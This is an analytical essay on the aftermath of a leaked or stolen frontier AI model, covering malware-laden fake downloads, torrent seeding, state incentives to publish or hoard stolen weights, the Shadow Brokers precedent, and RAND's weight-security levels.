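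The criminals had been running the same scheme since February 2026 and only changed the name of the software they claimed to offer. They had used more than 25 brands, including the cybercrime tool WormGPT, so some of their victims probably wanted to commit crimes themselves. Trend Micro found 104 GitHub repositories with related names from the week after the leak and confirmed that two of them distributed malware. Those two could still reach many people if a search engine ranked them highly.

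A leaked frontier model would make even better bait. Few people could download a terabyte, but many would be tempted by a small file labeled as a compressed version. They would have no official checksum to check it against, and people looking for stolen weights would be unlikely to complain to the police. Enough fakes could make cautious people give up, so the real model would reach fewer people.

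Sometimes the bait includes a real model. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reported that a scan in November had found five "uncensored" models rigged to infect their users. The five had 2,428 downloads in total, but probably far fewer people had run the malware, because most of the downloads were of two models whose publisher had added its trigger only the day before the count. Two of the files contained real weights with the malware attached. A fraudster who did the same with a leaked model would want as many people as possible to download it, and might seed it for months.

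### Would criminals keep it online?

Criminals sometimes give valuable things away. In May 2026, TeamPCP published the code of its own worm, a program that spreads by itself from one software package to others. Flare's *Supply Chain Ransomware* concluded that other attackers had already copied it. Publishing it may have impressed other criminals, and copycats make it harder for investigators to tell who is behind an attack. A thief might release a stolen model for the same reasons. But the worm was a small program that TeamPCP had already used, so the group lost little by sharing it.

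Extortionists have also used BitTorrent. In August 2023 the group Clop began publishing stolen data as torrents because downloads from its site on the anonymous Tor network were too slow for large files. Clop needed the data to stay available long enough to frighten its victims.

A thief who wanted to carry out a threat to publish a frontier model would have a similar reason to seed it at first, but would not need to for long. A rented server uploading at a gigabit per second could send about ten copies of a terabyte file in a day. If three of the recipients were hobbyists willing to keep seeding, the thief could then switch the server off.

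## Would states spread a leaked model or keep it to themselves?

A state that stole a frontier model would probably keep it secret, at least for the first few months. It would usually gain more by using the weights quietly and keeping its access to the developer's systems than by publishing them to hurt or embarrass a rival. If the weights were already online, a state would have no secret to protect, but it would also have little reason to seed them, since it could download one copy and run it on its own machines.

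### Why a state that stole the weights would keep quiet

A state never has a stolen model to itself, because the developer still has it. But secrecy keeps the model from other countries and stops the developer from learning that somebody has a copy. The state's hackers could use the model to find flaws in foreign networks, and its AI companies could study the weights to improve their own models. If the state published the weights, hostile neighbours could do the same, and so could criminals who might attack the state's own banks.

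Publishing would also risk exposing the person who took the files or the security flaw used to get them. The developer could work out which version had leaked and roughly when somebody copied it, then check who had access at the time. The security writer Schneier (2017) argued in *Who is Publishing NSA and CIA Secrets, and Why?* that no country would publish what a spy had delivered while the spy was still at risk, because an agency that betrayed a source that way would never get another.

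A working route into a developer's systems may be worth more than any one model, since the leading developers release a new one every few months. Reusing it is also relatively cheap. The American research institute RAND (2024) points out that states build hacking tools and infrastructure they can use many times, so each further operation costs much less than the first.

### Reasons to publish

A state might publish a model to damage the company that made it. Most Western businesses would avoid stolen weights, though, so the company would probably suffer more from embarrassment and nervous investors than from lost sales.

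China has a particular reason to hesitate, because a free American frontier model would compete with its own open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that China releases these models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them, and that Chinese developers have started to make money from it. China can also put pressure on American companies without stealing anything. Williams (2026) warned in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open ones.

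A state that wants to arm an ally with a leaked model can privately give it a copy. But the ally might lose the copy, sell it or publish it during a quarrel, so a cautious state would keep the weights and let the ally send questions to the model.

A state could also publish a stolen model to hide who stole it. If the state's companies sold services that run on the model, the developer might recognise it by its fingerprint. If the weights had never appeared in public, the developer would then suspect the companies or their government of stealing them. After an anonymous leak, the companies could say they had downloaded the weights like everyone else. But the developer would also learn from the leak that somebody had broken in, so this plan makes sense only for a state that wants to use the model openly.

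The copy could also get out by accident. Governments often pay private companies to hack for them, and those companies have leaks too. In February 2024, somebody posted on GitHub internal documents from I-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for the country's police and intelligence agencies. In the US, Hal Martin, a contractor for the main electronic spying agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), hoarded its secrets at home. Every extra ministry, laboratory or contractor that gets the weights adds to this risk.

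### Weighing secrecy against release

Schneier thought a state would release stolen secrets only when the embarrassment or the message to its rival was worth more than the intelligence. For a stolen model, we can write this as

*R* > *E*(*t*) + *A*,

where *R* is what the state expects to gain by publishing, after allowing for retaliation. *E*(*t*) is the exclusive value that remains *t* months after the theft, and *A* is the value of the way into the developer's systems, which publishing would probably close.

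Suppose exclusive use of the model is worth $200 million a month at first and falls steadily to nothing after six months, when the state's own models catch up. The remaining exclusive value, in millions of dollars, is then

*E*(*t*) = 200 × (6 − *t*)² / 12.

Suppose also that the way in is worth $300 million for as long as it works. Publishing would do $300 million of damage to the rival, but there is a 20% chance that the rival proves who did it and retaliates, which would cost the publishing state $1 billion. The expected gain from publishing is $300 million − 0.2 × $1 billion, or $100 million.

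| Months since the theft | Exclusive value left | Value of secrecy if the way in still works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $600 million | $900 million |
| 2 | $267 million | $567 million |
| 4 | $67 million | $367 million |
| 6 | nothing | $300 million |

With these numbers, a state that can still get into the developer's systems never publishes, even when the model is obsolete. If the developer discovers the break-in and shuts the state out, only the exclusive value remains, and publishing becomes the better choice after about three and a half months. A developer that fixes its security could therefore make a leak more likely, although it would also protect its next model.

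The result depends heavily on the chance of retaliation. If the rival has a 30% chance of proving who did it, instead of 20%, the state gains nothing by publishing. The example also assumes that the damage to the rival stays the same as the model ages, which is reasonable for embarrassment but not for lost sales. If the damage shrank in proportion to the model's lead, the expected gain from publishing would fall to zero after two months, when secrecy would still be worth $267 million, so the state would never publish.

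All the dollar figures are guesses. A government that was losing a war or already under heavy sanctions might care much less about retaliation and publish the model at once.

### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the NSA's hacking tools and offered to auction the rest. The group released more in stages until April 2017. Most of the files dated from around 2013, so somebody may have held them for about three years before publishing.

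Other people soon used the tools. The last large release included EternalBlue, which let an attacker take over a Windows computer across a network. Microsoft had fixed the flaw a month earlier, but many people had not installed the update. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, used EternalBlue to infect hundreds of thousands of machines. Another attack, NotPetya, used it in June and did more than $10 billion of damage, by the White House's estimate. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. Users also adapted one of the leaked tools to work on newer versions of Cisco's network software, according to De Tomas Colatin's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*.

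Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were. Schneier guessed Russia. He argued that criminals would have used the tools themselves and that a whistleblower would have published sooner, and he thought only Russia and China were both able to steal the tools and willing to publish them. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked the agency's documents in 2013, also suspected Russia. He saw the release as a warning to the United States, according to eWeek's *NSA's Equation Group Allegedly Hacked*. American officials were then deciding how to respond to the hacking of the Democratic Party, and anyone with the NSA's tools could help trace attacks back to the agency.

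In *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, Schneier (2017) acknowledged a weakness in the theory that Russia was behind the group. The tools were much more valuable as secrets, because Russia could have used them to detect American hacking and to attack other countries. Publishing them also gave them to attackers who then hit Russia, where WannaCry infected about a thousand interior ministry computers. Schneier conceded that a lone hacker might have stumbled on the files. In *Leaked NSA Hacking Tools*, Schneier (2019) wrote that most people believed the group was a front for the Russian government.

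It is risky to conclude from a leak's timing and contents that a state was behind it. Schneier used much the same reasoning to guess that Russia was behind the leak of CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks began publishing in 2017. But in 2022 an American jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer with a grudge against the agency, of giving the tools to WikiLeaks. If a frontier model were leaked online, people would probably blame a rival state at first, even though an angry employee might have leaked it.

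A different group secretly used some of the NSA's tools, which the public learned only in 2019. Symantec's *Buckeye* found that hackers it calls Buckeye began using a version of one tool in March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published it. The hackers targeted Hong Kong, Belgium and several other places, probably to get information. The US Justice Department believes Buckeye worked for China's Ministry of State Security, according to Engadget's *Chinese spies reportedly repurposed NSA tools used to hack their computers (updated)* (2019).

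Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely rebuilt the tool after recording an American attack as it crossed a network. Nobody could rebuild a model's weights that way. The nearest equivalent is to train another model on the original's answers. In September, the NSA and two other agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). Buckeye seemed to disappear in mid-2017, but somebody went on using its version of the tool until at least September 2018. Symantec could not tell whether Buckeye had passed it to another group. A state's contractors might pass on a stolen model, which could then spread to several groups without ever appearing in public.

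A state would give up less by publishing a stolen model than by publishing a hacking tool. After the Shadow Brokers released the NSA's tools, the tools stopped working on any computer with the security updates installed. A model would keep working after publication, so the state would lose only its advantage over other countries and its access to the developer's systems. The Shadow Brokers' release may therefore understate how willing a state would be to publish an old model.

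### Could a state steal the weights?

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights. These range from tricking staff into giving away passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND then ranked five categories of attackers and defined a security level that should stop each one.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of such an operation |
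|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading spy agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

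If a stolen model were worth the $600 million assumed earlier, a $10 million operation would be worthwhile even with a 2% chance of success.

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below Level 3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

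Anthropic objected that RAND made its assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the exact level, but Anthropic does not claim it can stop a capable state. Faisal writes that Anthropic, in its August risk report, described state attackers who use previously unknown flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards and added that no frontier developer could stop them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay published several months before the newspaper's report, also put the leading companies at about Level 3.

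Mehta (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen wanted the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures could slow down the companies' research.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, and the known cases involve other company information or employee accounts. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned about its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that a security startup called Hacktron took over two OpenAI employees' accounts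 in July.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that no state has stolen a model, because a state that had stolen one and kept it secret would look much like a state that had never tried. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the public had never learned about the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of.

### If the weights were already public

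Military researchers already use models that anyone can download. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT from one of Meta's early Llama models. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model further on about 100,000 military dialogues. They wanted it to help gather intelligence and support decisions in the field, but did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

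Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce that against the Chinese army. The company called the researchers' use unauthorised and said one outdated model hardly mattered when China was investing so much in its own AI. Days later, it allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

Meta had an interest in playing down ChatBIT, but the Chinese army now has much better models from Chinese companies, which supports the view that China would gain little from a public leak. An annex of the House Homeland Security Committee's report covers the army's Cyberspace Force and Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models. In early December, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reported that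 researchers think China's open models are helping it catch up with the United States.

China could still benefit in areas where its models are further behind, such as hacking. Its companies also have the engineers and chips to learn from the weights, and could study how the developer designed the model as well as imitate it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* treats a developer's unpublished methods as a separate secret whose loss could reduce a technological lead. Some of those methods might be visible in the weights and the files leaked with them.

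Harjas worries about a more extreme case, in which China steals a model that can do AI research better than people can. He argues that this would erase America's lead and leave its developers no time for safety. A public leak would do the same, but would also give the model to everyone else. The countries with the most chips could then run the most copies, so China would gain far more from such a model than from a slightly better chatbot.

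The opposing view is that states with plenty of computing power and no frontier developer would gain the most. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building very large data centres, and their own models are well behind the best. If each chip used 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, a 100-megawatt data centre could power about 67,000 chips, enough to run more than 8,000 copies of a compressed trillion-parameter model. But both countries need American permission to buy advanced chips, and could lose it if they openly ran a stolen American model. They can also buy access to frontier models legally, so a leak would mainly give them independence from the developers.

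Russia, Iran and North Korea have fewer chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve them, and they are already under heavy sanctions. They would not need a large data centre for espionage or theft. Renting eight chips costs about $140,000 a year at the price used earlier, while RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. If a model helped with one theft of that size, the proceeds would cover a year's chip rental thousands of times over. If the leaked model were much better at hacking than the free ones, these states would probably gain the most from it in the first few months.

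None of these governments would need to help the model circulate, and one that altered it for military use would have good reason to keep its version secret. But a hostile government could help the model spread by ignoring the developer's complaints about a server on its territory. That would take almost no effort, and the people running the server could supply the weights to the rest of the world.
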